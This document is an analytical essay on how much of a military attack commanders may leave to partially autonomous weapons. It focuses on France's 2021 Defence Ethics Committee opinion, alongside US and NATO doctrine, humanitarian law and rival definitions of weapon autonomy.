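# Human control over targeting in partially autonomous weapons: what national ethics principles require

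## Weapons with autonomous functions and the decision to attack

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, can select a target and apply force to it without further human intervention. This definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. Landmines meet the definition, as do the guns that warships have used against incoming missiles since the 1980s. In many more weapons, a machine does part of the work of an attack, such as finding and tracking targets, and people do the rest. Since 2012, when the United States issued its first directive on the subject, defence ministries, advisory councils and ethics committees in several countries have written principles on how much of an attack a commander may leave to a machine and who is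 responsible for the result.

### The steps of an attack

A hypothetical case shows where a machine can be involved in the decision to attack. A commander wants to fly helicopters along a valley at night, but somewhere in the valley the enemy has a mobile radar that directs anti-aircraft missiles.

The attack starts with an aim, which here is to keep the radar from detecting the helicopters until they have passed. Destroying the radar or jamming it could achieve this. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them in accordance with the commander's objectives. Software can compare the options or estimate how far each would weaken the air defence, but the commander has to set the objective.

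In the next step, the search, drones film the valley, satellites photograph it, and receivers scan for radar signals. People once went through all this material by hand, but software now does much of the sifting. Guillaud (2026), in *Comprendre les défaillances de la chaîne d'élimination automatisée*, summarises a simplified, fictional account of an AI-assisted attack, which the AI Now Institute and the conflict monitor Airwars published to explain how such attacks work. In it, decision-support systems merge internet text, satellite images, intercepted telecommunications and drone video. Such systems make proposals but do not fire, so the ICRC leaves them outside its definition of an autonomous weapon. The law of armed conflict still covers their use, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI make clear.

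Identification means establishing what a detected object is, such as a radar of a certain model. A machine does this by comparing what its sensors measure (shape, heat, speed, radio emissions) with a stored target profile. Classification means deciding whether the object is enemy, friendly or civilian, and whether it may be attacked or is protected. Classification is harder. If both armies use the same Soviet-built radar, the signal alone does not show whose it is, so someone has to use other knowledge, such as where friendly units are at the time.

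Selection is the choice of this radar, among everything found, as the thing to attack. Whether a person or the machine makes that choice depends on how specific the order is. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) treats a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group that an operator can select, but not "a particular model of tank". Similarly, a commander who points to the radar behind the farm has selected the target, but one who orders an attack on any radar of that model in the valley has chosen a type and an area, and the machine will select the target.

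An authorised person then approves the attack. Under NATO's doctrine, calling something a "target" does not mean that attacking it is lawful, and a legal assessment must come before any engagement. A machine can carry out checks that inform the approval, such as estimating how far fragments will fly. It can also run in a mode that requires no approval for the individual target. In that case, the human approval comes earlier, when a commander authorises the mission, and it covers targets that nobody has seen yet.

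Engagement is the application of force. Even in quite old weapons, a machine does most of this, timing the shot and steering the missile over the last stretch. A person may still be able to call off the attack. Damage assessment follows. A drone films the site, software compares the images with earlier ones, and the commander judges whether the helicopters can fly. If the weapon selected its own target, people may not learn what it hit until this assessment.

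In practice, staffs return to earlier steps and divide the process differently. AI Now and Airwars count six stages, from sensors to post-strike assessment. Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026) finds that autonomy is already present throughout the process, in observation, identification, selection and strike.

### From remote control to no supervision

In remote operation, a person selects and fires on targets from a distance. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, sits on the ground, sometimes thousands of kilometres away, and uses a satellite link to fly the aircraft, watch its video and release its missiles. The crew's distance from the battlefield does not indicate how autonomous the weapon is, and a Reaper crew may look at a target for longer than a pilot overhead would.

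Other weapons find and track targets, then wait for approval of each attack. In one mode of the American Patriot air-defence system, the radar and computer detect, track and classify an object and present it to the crew, who decide whether to launch. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after launch, if tactics and procedures make it likely that the missile's seeker will find only the chosen target.

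In supervised operation, the weapon selects and engages targets while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, works this way against missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. The crew has little time to stop the gun, because a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds. In practice, the crew's main decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic beforehand.

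When a weapon operates without supervision, no one even watches it. Israel's Harpy is a small aircraft with a warhead in its nose. Its crew chooses the area, the kind of radar signal to look for and the time of launch. The Harpy then circles the area until it detects a matching signal and dives on the source, with no further input from the crew. The commander in the valley could destroy the radar with either a Harpy or a Reaper, but a person would pick out the target only if the commander used the Reaper.

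These degrees describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. The Patriot also has an automatic mode, and its crew can switch from approving each launch to supervising by changing a setting. This is one reason official definitions differ. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve of them from states and international organisations. The Phalanx is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition but not under China's 2018 definition, which covers only lethal weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that learn beyond what people expect of them. In 2021 the French Defence Ethics Committee drew its line at weapons able to change their own rules of operation. A government that defines the term narrowly can therefore support a ban on "autonomous weapons" without giving up any weapon it owns.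 Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what the term means.

The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles, radars, warships and similar objects, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator able to intervene. It also sees these limits loosening. *Pour la première fois, des drones entièrement autonomes de l'armée ukrainienne*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, describes a test in Ukraine in which drones set to eliminate any presence in a defined zone killed soldiers with no human intervention. If this single press account is right, autonomous weapons have already been used against people as well as objects.

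### Why armed forces want autonomy

The oldest reason for letting a weapon attack without human approval of each shot is speed. Against a missile seconds from impact, a crew that had to approve each shot would often be too late. An attacker can also send more missiles or drones at once than a crew can deal with one by one. With both problems in mind, the US Department of Defense exempts certain supervised defensive systems from its special senior review. These systems must be for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and their targets must be materiel, not people.

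An enemy can disarm a remotely operated drone by jamming its radio link, unless the drone can finish the attack alone. The difficulty is deciding how much it may do alone. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive, since replaced, required that if semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms lost communications, they must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Letting a drone fly on to a target that a person has picked is a modest step, but letting it look for a new one is more serious, because nobody can watch it once the link is lost.

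Armed forces also hope to expose fewer of their own soldiers. This is a good argument for uncrewed weapons but a weaker one for autonomous target selection, because the crew of a remotely piloted Reaper is already out of range. It is stronger only where communication links fail or there are too few operators for the number of machines. So the case for autonomy is strongest for supervised defence against incoming missiles, where targets are easy to recognise and there is very little time to respond. That case does not automatically apply to a weapon that searches for targets among houses and traffic.

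### The rules that apply to every attack

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, predates these weapons but applies to them. In 2019, the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, reaffirmed that the law applies.

Distinction means that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A military radar qualifies by its nature, while a civilian van qualifies by its use, and only while it is carrying troops to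 the front. The ICRC argues that a fixed target profile works to some extent for the radar but not for the van, and that it works worst for people, since raising one's hands to surrender and raising a weapon may look much alike to a sensor.

States disagree on what to do when it is unclear whether a person or object is civilian. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, presumes civilian status in such cases. The United States, which never ratified the protocol, entered a reservation to the NATO doctrine on this point. It holds that customary law contains no such presumption, and that a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. For a machine that classifies targets by probability, this disagreement affects how probable it must be that a target is lawful before the machine may fire.

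Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The person responsible makes this comparison before the attack, without a formula, based on what can reasonably be foreseen. The answer may differ depending on whether the radar in the valley stands in an open field or beside a clinic. The commander may count the value of opening the whole air corridor if the strike is part of one coordinated attack on the air defences, but may not count a vaguer benefit to the war.

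The duty of precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to spare civilians. This includes verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing with care, warning people where circumstances permit, and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The ICRC concludes that if a commander could use another weapon that leaves time to intervene, the duty of precaution may require using it instead of an autonomous one.

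All these rules presuppose someone who judges a particular attack, but with a Harpy it is not obvious when that person does so. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last point at which a person can assess it. The commander must then be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. This may be possible for an hour over an empty valley, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a day over a town. The ICRC admits that views differ on when an attack begins, and it has a stake in the debate because it is campaigning for a treaty. Still, the alternative is clearly flawed, because if the attack began only when the radar started transmitting, nobody would be judging it at that moment.

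A legal review comes much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each state party to determine at that stage whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan are parties. The United States is not, but its Department of Defense requires reviews under its own rules. Reviewers assess the weapon in its normal or expected use, so a commander can still use an approved weapon unlawfully, for example in a crowded street. Reviewers also need to be able to predict what the weapon will do. The ICRC holds that the state must review the weapon again if later changes, including those made through machine learning, affect how it selects or engages targets.

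### Advice, directives, doctrine and treaties

The texts that set out principles on human control differ widely in authority. An opinion from an ethics committee or advisory council, however firmly worded, is not binding until a minister or parliament turns it into an instruction or a law, and a minister may adopt only part of it.

A defense ministry's directive binds only the ministry itself. The American directive applies to the military departments, the combatant commands and every other body in the Department of Defense, but not to allies or enemies. The department can also rewrite it, as it did in 2023, and in cases of urgent military need the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the special approvals it requires.

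NATO describes its targeting doctrine as guidance for commanders and their staffs, and member states can record reservations to it. The United States, for example, defines a "target" more narrowly than NATO does and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations, so officers in the same headquarters may be working from different rules.

A treaty binds the states that join it, and a later minister cannot simply waive it. Customary law, which comes from the settled practice of states, also binds states that have not joined the treaty. Under both, the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack remain accountable for judging whether it is lawful. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons as a class. Loupia (2026), in *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*, reports that governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to prepare a text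 by 2028, whose rules may be optional.

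## France's 2021 opinion: the line between fully and partially autonomous weapons

### From a speech to an opinion

Florence Parly, then France's minister for the armed forces, set out the ministry's plans for artificial intelligence in *Intelligence artificielle et défense* (2019), a speech she gave at Saclay, near Paris, on 5 April. She promised that Terminator would not parade on the Champs-Élysées. An article that December, *France's armed forces minister: How AI figures into operational superiority* (2019), stated the promise more exactly, saying that France would not let a fully autonomous machine, one that would "escape any form of human control", decide who lives or dies. That left open what France would do with weapons that choose and attack targets on their own but remain under human control in some other way.

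At the end of 2019, two members of the National Assembly, de Ganay and Gouttefarde, began studying lethal autonomous weapons. They held about thirty hearings over nearly seven months. In their July 2020 report, *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, they concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not exist but might appear in the medium term. They saw no use for such weapons in armies, because no commander would accept a machine beyond control. They thought the use of relatively autonomous weapons was a more important question, and worried that the debate over "killer robots" would slow French research on military AI.

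At Saclay, Parly had also announced an ethics committee for the ministry. According to the Ministère des Armées, she named its 18 members in December 2019 and installed them in January 2020. On 10 January she asked them for an opinion on autonomous lethal weapons. The committee's chair was Bernard Pêcheur, a former section president at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Its members included a former chief of the defence staff, a former head of the army, a neurologist, a historian, a bank president and an engineer from the national aerospace research centre. About eight of the 18 were serving officers or ministry officials, and none came from the Red Cross or the campaigns to ban autonomous weapons.

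The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems*, dated 29 April 2021, contains six principles and 25 guidelines, none of them binding. According to the trade publication ActuIA, the ministry called the opinion independent and promised to respond once its departments had absorbed the conclusions. In the same statement, the ministry condemned the development, use and export of fully autonomous weapons, which it described in almost the committee's own words. It thus adopted the committee's definition immediately without committing itself to the rest of the opinion.

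In Principle P1, the committee asked for the issue to be examined "solely" in light of what is particular to the armed forces: their constitutional mission, military status and ethics, and the law that governs combat. It excluded decision-support software, remotely operated weapons and the gendarmerie, a police force with military status. It included cyber weapons that can kill, for example through an attack on a hospital.

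### The two definitions

In philosophy, autonomy is the human ability to set one's own rules. The committee denies that any machine has this ability, because people write the software, including any rule that allows it to disregard its other rules. In the weaker sense used in robotics, a robot has decision-making autonomy if it can compute and carry out non-trivial actions in a changing environment, independently of any person or other device, to meet a specification that people have written. Both French definitions use the robotics sense.

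A fully autonomous weapon (LAWS in the English text, SALA in the French) is a lethal weapon whose programming enables it to change its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond a fixed framework of use. It must also be able to compute decisions and act on them without human command assessing the situation. In the earlier example of the valley with the mobile radar, suppose a commander sends a weapon to attack radars of one model, inside the valley, until dawn. The weapon would be fully autonomous if its software could add radio trucks to the list of targets, or pursue a radar over the ridge, when no officer had considered either step. This would be true even if it never did so, because the definition concerns what the weapon is capable of. Software that only got better during the night at recognising that radar model would stay within the framework and would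 not make the weapon fully autonomous.

A partially autonomous weapon (PALWS, or SALIA) is one to which command can assign the computation and execution of tasks in critical functions. The committee's examples are identification, classification, interception and engagement, so the category includes machines that identify an object and then fire on it. Command must first assess the situation. It is responsible for the assignment, which must be limited in time and space and subject to other conditions. The weapon must have technical safeguards or inherent features that prevent failures and misuse, and that keep command from giving up its duties to assess the situation and to report.

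"Situation assessment" has two meanings in the opinion. When the committee describes robots in general, it uses the phrase to mean perception, such as detecting a radar beside a road, and counts this among the machine's own computations. In the definitions, the phrase means the commander's reasoning about all the factors that influence the military situation, which ends in a decision on what to do. A machine may therefore recognise the radar, but a commander has to judge whether it is worth attacking at that moment.

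Some weapons fit neither definition. A drone that cannot change its rules is not fully autonomous, but if it has no protection against misuse and nothing makes its commander check the situation before launch, it is not partially autonomous either. The committee would presumably not want such a drone in service, but its refusal of fully autonomous weapons does not cover this case.

### Mines, fuzes and naval guns

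The committee treats automated weapons separately from autonomous ones. Its examples are an underwater mine that detects a warship and the proximity fuze of an air-to-air missile, which sets off the warhead when the target is near. Each has one main sensor and one main reaction. In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a committee member writing in a personal capacity, explains that an automated system always reacts the same way to the same stimulus, whereas autonomy involves an ability to learn and adjust in a changing environment.

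This distinction is easier to apply to a mine than to a naval gun. De Ganay and Gouttefarde regard the Phalanx, a naval gun, as automated because it responds to a known threat in a fixed way. The committee, however, brings up the Phalanx when it asks who would answer for an accident with a partially autonomous weapon. Gouttefarde gave colleagues another hard case, the Israeli Spice 250 glide bomb. It compares its sensor data with about 300 3D target models, and if it loses its main target, it can head for a secondary one by itself. The deputies asked their witnesses whether this was artificial intelligence and got different answers. A weapon's name doesn't reliably show how autonomous it is either, since the "A" in SCALP, a fairly conventional French cruise missile, stands for "autonome".

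The classification matters because most of the committee's conditions apply only to partially autonomous weapons. These conditions do not cover mines, although a mine may remain active long after the commander who laid it has gone. The committee notes that armed forces still search for underwater mines from the first half of the twentieth century.

### Four grounds for refusal

The committee calls the government's renunciation of fully autonomous weapons "unquestionably sound", and in principle P3 it extends that renunciation from use to manufacture and export. It gives four reasons for rejecting these weapons, some of which also count against partially autonomous ones.

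The committee argues that a fully autonomous weapon would break the chain of command. Orders pass downward, and each subordinate acts within the order received, but a machine that rewrites its rules does something nobody ordered. The deputies de Ganay and Gouttefarde say that armies want neither Rambo, who ignores the rules of engagement, nor Terminator. The chain-of-command argument does not apply to a weapon that cannot leave its framework. But the deputies also insist that a commander must be able to take back control at any moment, which is impossible with a partially autonomous weapon whenever its radio link is down. The French joint doctrine centre, whose definitions the committee reprints, tolerates a lost link, even one cut deliberately for stealth, if the weapon keeps strictly to the last framework it received.

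The deputies are stricter about firing and rule out leaving that decision to an autonomous system, since the commander could then no longer weigh the threat against the rules of engagement and the tactical situation. Even so, Gouttefarde accepted in debate that a human can no longer be in the loop against very fast missiles. The committee asks for a risk analysis of whether a machine may legitimately take over targeting and opening fire, but sets no general rule on this.

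The committee's constitutional argument is specific to France. It rests on articles 5, 15, 20 and 21 of the constitution, which deal with the powers of the president, the government and the prime minister. The committee takes from them the principle that these authorities must have "liberty of action to dispose of the armed forces". It cites two Constitutional Council decisions on the obligations of soldiers, from 2014 and 2015, and applies the principle to machines. If a weapon can alter its own mission, the president can no longer count on the armed forces to use or withhold force as ordered.

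This argument applies more strongly to a partially autonomous weapon the longer the weapon operates alone. Nobody thinks that shells diminish the president's authority, even though they can't be recalled in flight. But an armed vessel that patrols for three weeks in radio silence might follow all its rules and still sink a ship after the government has agreed to a ceasefire. Yet one of the benefits the committee expects from these weapons is that they can stay in an area for a long time.

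On humanitarian law, the committee says only that a fully autonomous weapon would give no assurance of compliance. It points out that some situations are very hard to program because soldiers themselves do not always resolve them the same way, such as when an armed person with an adult's build and childlike features threatens a soldier. But a machine that cannot change its rules would be no better at judging that person. The ability to change rules does add another problem. Taddeo and Blanchard cite a United Nations research institute's observation that a weapon that keeps learning in the field is no longer the one that officials verified for deployment. Still, any weapon that classifies people will have difficulty judging them. That difficulty is a good reason to keep partially autonomous weapons away from towns and human targets, but a weak basis for defining full autonomy by the ability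 to change rules.

The committee's last reason for rejecting fully autonomous weapons is the ethic of the French soldier: honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity. It fears that giving a machine the task of opening fire could cause an identity crisis or a collapse of cohesion in the armed forces. Partially autonomous weapons may also open fire, but the committee says, without giving an argument, that assigning functions to them is not in itself contrary to honour or dignity. It later warns that soldiers whom the machine has displaced from decisions may feel less involved in firing, leading to "detachment and loss of humanity". The committee therefore treats harm to the soldier's ethic as a reason to reject fully autonomous weapons but as a manageable risk in partially autonomous ones.

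The dignity in P3 is that of French soldiers, which fits the narrow inquiry of P1. Many critics care more about the person under attack. According to Taddeo and Blanchard's summary, these critics argue that a machine that makes the decision to kill violates the target's dignity, however sophisticated it is. If they are right, the objection applies to every partially autonomous weapon that selects people, whether or not it can rewrite its rules. One reply is that a more precise machine might kill fewer civilians, whose dignity also counts. The committee does not address this dispute.

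Under principle P6 of the opinion, future refusals of fully autonomous weapons, whether in French or international law, should not extend to partially autonomous weapons or to the automation of low-level functions. This exemption is conditional on human command respecting the constitutional principle, the continuity of the chain of command and humanitarian law. These conditions repeat three of the four grounds in P3, omitting military ethics.

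### Safeguards and an exception

The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) holds that fully and partially autonomous weapons differ in nature ("une différence de nature"). The difference lies in human involvement in certain critical functions, and under principle P5, proper use alone cannot secure it. The committee also requires safeguards, such as protective devices, technical qualification and certification, or a design that prevents failures and misuse. For example, if a navy buys a drone whose software can enlarge its own search area and orders its crews never to switch that function on, their obedience is not enough to make the drone a partially autonomous weapon, even though it behaves like one while they obey.

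This is sensible, because crews under pressure break rules, and a state that relied on their good conduct could own fully autonomous weapons under another name. But the wording leaves room for a weaker reading. P5 asks for "technical and organisational safeguards", whereas paragraph 55, which leads up to it, says "technical or organisational" in the English text. Under the looser wording, a procedure that requires two officers to approve the function might be enough, even though the machine would still have the capability.

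Paragraph 55 also contains an exception. After explaining that a fully autonomous weapon may leave the limits of its mission in space and time, the committee concedes that, in rare cases, "overriding the specifications" might help an operation and so be acceptable to command. It does not say who would do the overriding. If a drone's target drives out of the approved area and a commander approves a new one, an officer has assessed the change and the principle is intact. If the drone extends the area itself, and the commander has only accepted in advance that it might, the drone comes very close to the committee's own definition of a fully autonomous weapon. The guidelines for use support the reading in which a commander decides, because they require the chain of command to intervene before any departure from the framework. But the committee also writes, in a later passage, that a study of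 individual functions could identify "acceptable departures from set principles".

### A ban on something nobody wanted

Jeangène Vilmer himself raises the main objection to the opinion, and calls it legitimate: France may have defined fully autonomous weapons as "something nobody ever wanted" and, under cover of rejecting them, legitimised the weapons that armies do want. Gouttefarde had already told the Assembly's defence committee that the weapon in France's "pure and perfect" definition did not exist and probably never would, if only because it could turn against its designer. In a note annexed to the deputies' report, Bastien Lachaud of the left-wing party La France insoumise warned that a narrow definition should not obscure the grave misuses possible with the wider class of weapons, and said he wanted internationally recognised red lines for specific cases.

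The permitted category is wide. Jeangène Vilmer writes that it could include existing weapons such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, both loitering munitions like the Harpy, and the American drone warship Sea Hunter. In an appendix, the committee acknowledges that the French joint doctrine centre may classify as "semi-autonomous" a weapon that the ICRC calls autonomous, and that the difference matters for some weapons in service.

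The definition also does not exclude people as targets. For the legal review of a new weapon, the committee proposes asking whether the system should be able to open fire without human intervention and, if so, whether on enemies or on enemy systems, and it leaves either answer open. It also suggests that attacking a possibly manned vehicle in a forbidden zone could be legitimate, given sufficient guarantees against collateral damage.

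The reported Ukrainian drone attack on soldiers shows how little France's refusal of fully autonomous weapons covers. The drones were reportedly given a zone and a rule to eliminate any presence there, and they followed the rule, so they would not be fully autonomous in the French sense. Humanitarian law would still forbid France to use them where civilians or wounded soldiers might be present, because an order to attack whatever is there makes no distinction between people. That prohibition does not depend on the committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

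Jeangène Vilmer replies that the committee did not intend to legitimise any category. He argues that people treat "autonomous" as a yes-or-no property, assume that an autonomous weapon is fully autonomous, and so argue about a machine that no one wants. Since autonomy comes in degrees, he thinks it is more useful to name the weapons in between and ask on what conditions they would be acceptable. The opinion partly supports his account, because most of its guidelines concern partially autonomous weapons and a long chapter deals with their risks. It is harder to agree that the committee legitimised nothing, because in P6 it asks lawmakers in France and abroad to exempt all partially autonomous weapons from their prohibitions. The debate has also been slow to shift as he hoped. The French strategic institute FMES (2025) found that it still concentrated largely on fully autonomous weapons and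 wanted it to include other systems.

### Narrow and broad definitions

The parliamentary report contains both a broad definition and a narrow one. De Ganay and Gouttefarde first adopt a definition from Jeangène Vilmer's testimony, which covers weapons able to choose and engage a target alone, without human intervention, in a changing environment. This definition does not require the weapon to rewrite its rules. They then use a six-level scale by the researcher Thierry Berthier, which runs from remote control at L0 to a weapon without human supervision at L5. At L4, the machine selects the target and decides to fire, but a supervisor can deactivate it. At L5, people can regain control only by destroying the weapon. The deputies have no doubt that only L5 corresponds to an autonomous lethal weapon. An L4 weapon whose supervisor does not intervene therefore meets the broad definition but not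 the narrow one.

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions and found similarly high thresholds elsewhere. Their French example is a 2016 working paper, which required a total absence of human supervision, with no link of any kind to the chain of command, and stated that such weapons did not yet exist. The ethics committee later dropped the requirement that there be no link to the chain of command and made the change of rules central. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that defining weapons that do not exist diverts attention from the problems of existing ones and leaves declarations about a ban with no practical effect. They mainly criticise the United Kingdom, whose definition at the time covered only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". They credit France for mentioning learning, because a weapon that adapts is harder to predict. Only China's definition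 also mentioned it.

Taddeo and Blanchard instead define a weapon as autonomous if, without the intervention of another agent, it can change its own internal states to reach a goal in a changing environment and can identify, select or attack a target. It may also be able to change its transition rules, which determine how it passes from one state to the next, but their definition does not require this. The French committee made that ability the main test. Taddeo and Blanchard also treat human control as a matter of how people use a weapon, so a weapon can be autonomous and under control at the same time. The French committee would call many such weapons partially autonomous.

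Because so many definitions are in use, governments and campaigners can seem to agree when they do not. The legal commentary *French Defense Ethics Committee's Opinion* describes the French approach as in line with civil society's calls for a ban. But most campaigners, as the deputies note, define autonomous weapons broadly, and would forbid much of what the committee permits. The Harpy, for example, is autonomous under the ICRC and United States definitions, but partially autonomous at most under the French committee's. De Rochegonde (2022), in *Deus ex machina*, concludes that disputes over the word "autonomy" make it harder to classify and regulate these weapons.

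A state can, however, accept a broad definition and still keep some of the weapons it covers. In *L'Émergence des systèmes d'armes létales autonomes (SALA)*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE), the Swiss politician Cottier (2022) started from the ICRC's definition. The assembly's text separates weapons that existing international law already prohibits from other lethal weapons with partial autonomy, for which it proposes a separate legal framework. A government that took this route would have to admit that it owns autonomous weapons and then show that they meet the rules.

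## France's 2021 opinion: what a commander may assign to the machine

Under the French principles, an officer who uses a partially autonomous weapon must assess the situation before the weapon operates and must handle the reporting, and may not delegate either task to a machine. Between those two tasks, the machine may do much of the work, including recognising an object and firing at it, within limits that command has set. The French Defence Ethics Committee set out these rules in guidelines G4 to G9, on use, and G17, on design.

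### The officer's part and the machine's part

The committee's definition uses "assign" for the tasks command gives to the weapon. In the opinion, "delegation of authority" means that a commander gives a lower commander a clearly determined part of their own authority. A lieutenant who receives authority can question an order and must answer for how they carry it out, whereas a machine is only given tasks. Theatrum Belli's *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat*, a French military dossier, loses this distinction when it describes partially autonomous weapons as systems to which command agrees to "delegate" decision computations. The two are easy to confuse because the machine's tasks include classifying and engaging targets, which would require a pilot's judgement in a crewed aircraft.

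Command assigns the tasks "after assessing the situation". The definition sets no time limit on that assessment and does not require command to renew it while the weapon is operating. The English text calls assessment and reporting "duties", while the French text of the Comité d'éthique de la défense calls them *prérogatives*, powers that belong to command. Either way, officers will depend on the machine for both. If a drone is out of contact, its commander can report only what the drone recorded or what someone later finds on the ground.

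The opinion does not specify which rank makes these decisions. Under the French principle of subsidiarity, each level of command decides what it is able to decide. The committee expects higher levels to want more control over these weapons because the weapons are technically complex, but it leaves command to set the degree of control for each piece of equipment and each context. Each operation order specifies who is responsible for opening fire.

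### The employment framework

G6 is central to the scheme. It requires command to define, for every mission, an employment framework that sets the target, the limits in space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. The weapon must never operate without this framework, and engineers as well as officers must ensure that it is incapable of leaving it unless the chain of command intervenes.

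Each mission also has to fall within the weapon's wider field of employment. Command may change a mission on its own authority, but guideline G18 requires a regulated technical and operational process to change the field of employment. Pelliard, in *Ethique et systèmes d'armes autonomes*, illustrates the reason with an optical system that has learned to identify threats off Toulon, among hills, warships and yachts. The system will not suit Abu Dhabi, with its desert shore and traditional boats. If a captain moved it there, it could misidentify objects even if the captain's framework for the day's mission were faultless.

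Under G5, once a mission is under way, command must systematically evaluate the consequences of the weapon's lethal actions, and only the chain of command may change the mission's targets or cancel the mission. The opinion does not distinguish between cancelling a mission and withholding a single shot. Read literally, the second rule might therefore prevent a drone from breaking off its own attack when a bus appears, which the committee can hardly have meant. A more sensible reading is that only people may cancel the mission, but the machine can withhold a shot when its framework requires it. Besides adding to the record, the evaluation allows a commander who learns that the first strike hit the wrong vehicle to prevent a second, if the news arrives in time.

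Under G7, officers must receive an alert and expressly approve any new framework, however urgent the situation. The French version states this directly ("quelle que soit l'urgence"), while the English phrase "any urgent operational situation" could suggest a special procedure for urgent cases. Waiting for approval slows adaptation. The committee values these weapons partly because they adapt quickly, but it also sees quick adaptation as a risk of departing from doctrine. Commanders could recover some speed by preparing several frameworks in advance and approving one with a keystroke. G7 does not forbid this, but an officer who does it has assessed imagined situations and may know little about the real one.

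G4 applies from the first research through to use in the field. It calls for a systematic assessment of the risks that human control will weaken and that people will find it unacceptable to assign the use of force to a machine. The committee expects acceptability to vary with the situation, but the English translation makes its examples unclear. "Target neutralisation" translates *neutralisation ciblée*, which is nearer to targeted killing, and "reprisals" translates *riposte*, a response to an attack on French forces or on civilians. In the law of armed conflict, a reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy obey the law again, so a reader of the English could think the committee found such acts more acceptable when a machine carries them out.

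### Machines that task other machines, and machines that learn

Under G8, one partially autonomous weapon must not be able to give another a mission that departs from "the initial framework" unless the chain of command has validated it beforehand. Assigning missions within the framework is therefore allowed. This is clear enough when all the machines share one framework, but when they belong to units with different areas and hours, "the initial framework" could mean the sender's or the receiver's. A cautious reading requires both frameworks to permit the mission, since otherwise a unit could escape its own limits by passing a target to another unit with looser ones.

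The committee introduces G8 with the concern that software based on machine learning may change the rules of its own weapon, or of another, during a mission, but G8 covers only the assignment of missions. If one drone sends another a revised threshold for recognising a tank, it has not assigned a mission, but the second drone may now fire at things it would have ignored before. The general rule in G6 applies only if the revision takes the drone outside its framework, and most frameworks would not specify recognition thresholds.

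French forces will need answers to this fairly soon. The Senate report *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026) describes PENDRAGON, an experimental robotic combat unit planned for 2027. It is to combine about twenty ground and air machines that cooperate autonomously, under tactical reasoning software that re-evaluates its plan in real time. The ministry's AI agency told the senators that the software will eventually propose tactical options that are new to current doctrine. G6 treats the employment framework as a way to translate doctrine into a mission, and it is harder to see how a commander does that with tactics that are not yet in doctrine.

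G9 concerns learning during a mission. The committee warns that the weapon may behave in unexpected ways outside its intended use, and that a gap may open between what it can do, what command intends to do with it and what the troops have trained for. The committee prefers that learning happen later, off-line, so that people can check the data and the resulting changes, but the French wording (*plutôt*) makes this a preference, not a prohibition. In G9, the committee asks only that someone specify the conditions under which a weapon may learn on a mission and use what it has learned to compute new tasks, and it proposes no conditions of its own. Five years later, Le Gleut and colleagues still describe the choice between frozen and adapting algorithms as something users must define precisely.

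### Taking back control

G17 asks for mechanisms that keep the use of the weapon under human control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary". An off switch is thus optional. The committee considers such a device of major importance but only one solution among several, and it wants solid grounds for choosing it. For cases where a person has to step in, paragraph 133 lists examples of what could make that possible:

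- self-destruction if the machine loses contact with command, adapted to its speed and surroundings
- constant communication between machine and command
- geographical tracking of the machine or machines
- a device that interrupts the manoeuvre or recalls the machine to base
- organisational methods, such as an order confirmed by two different means

Most of these need a working link. Without one, command can't follow the machine on a map or recall it, and only self-destruction still works. Double confirmation makes an accidental or forged order to attack less likely. It helps less with an order to stop, because a delay of a few seconds may matter and a mistaken stop usually does much less harm than a mistaken attack.

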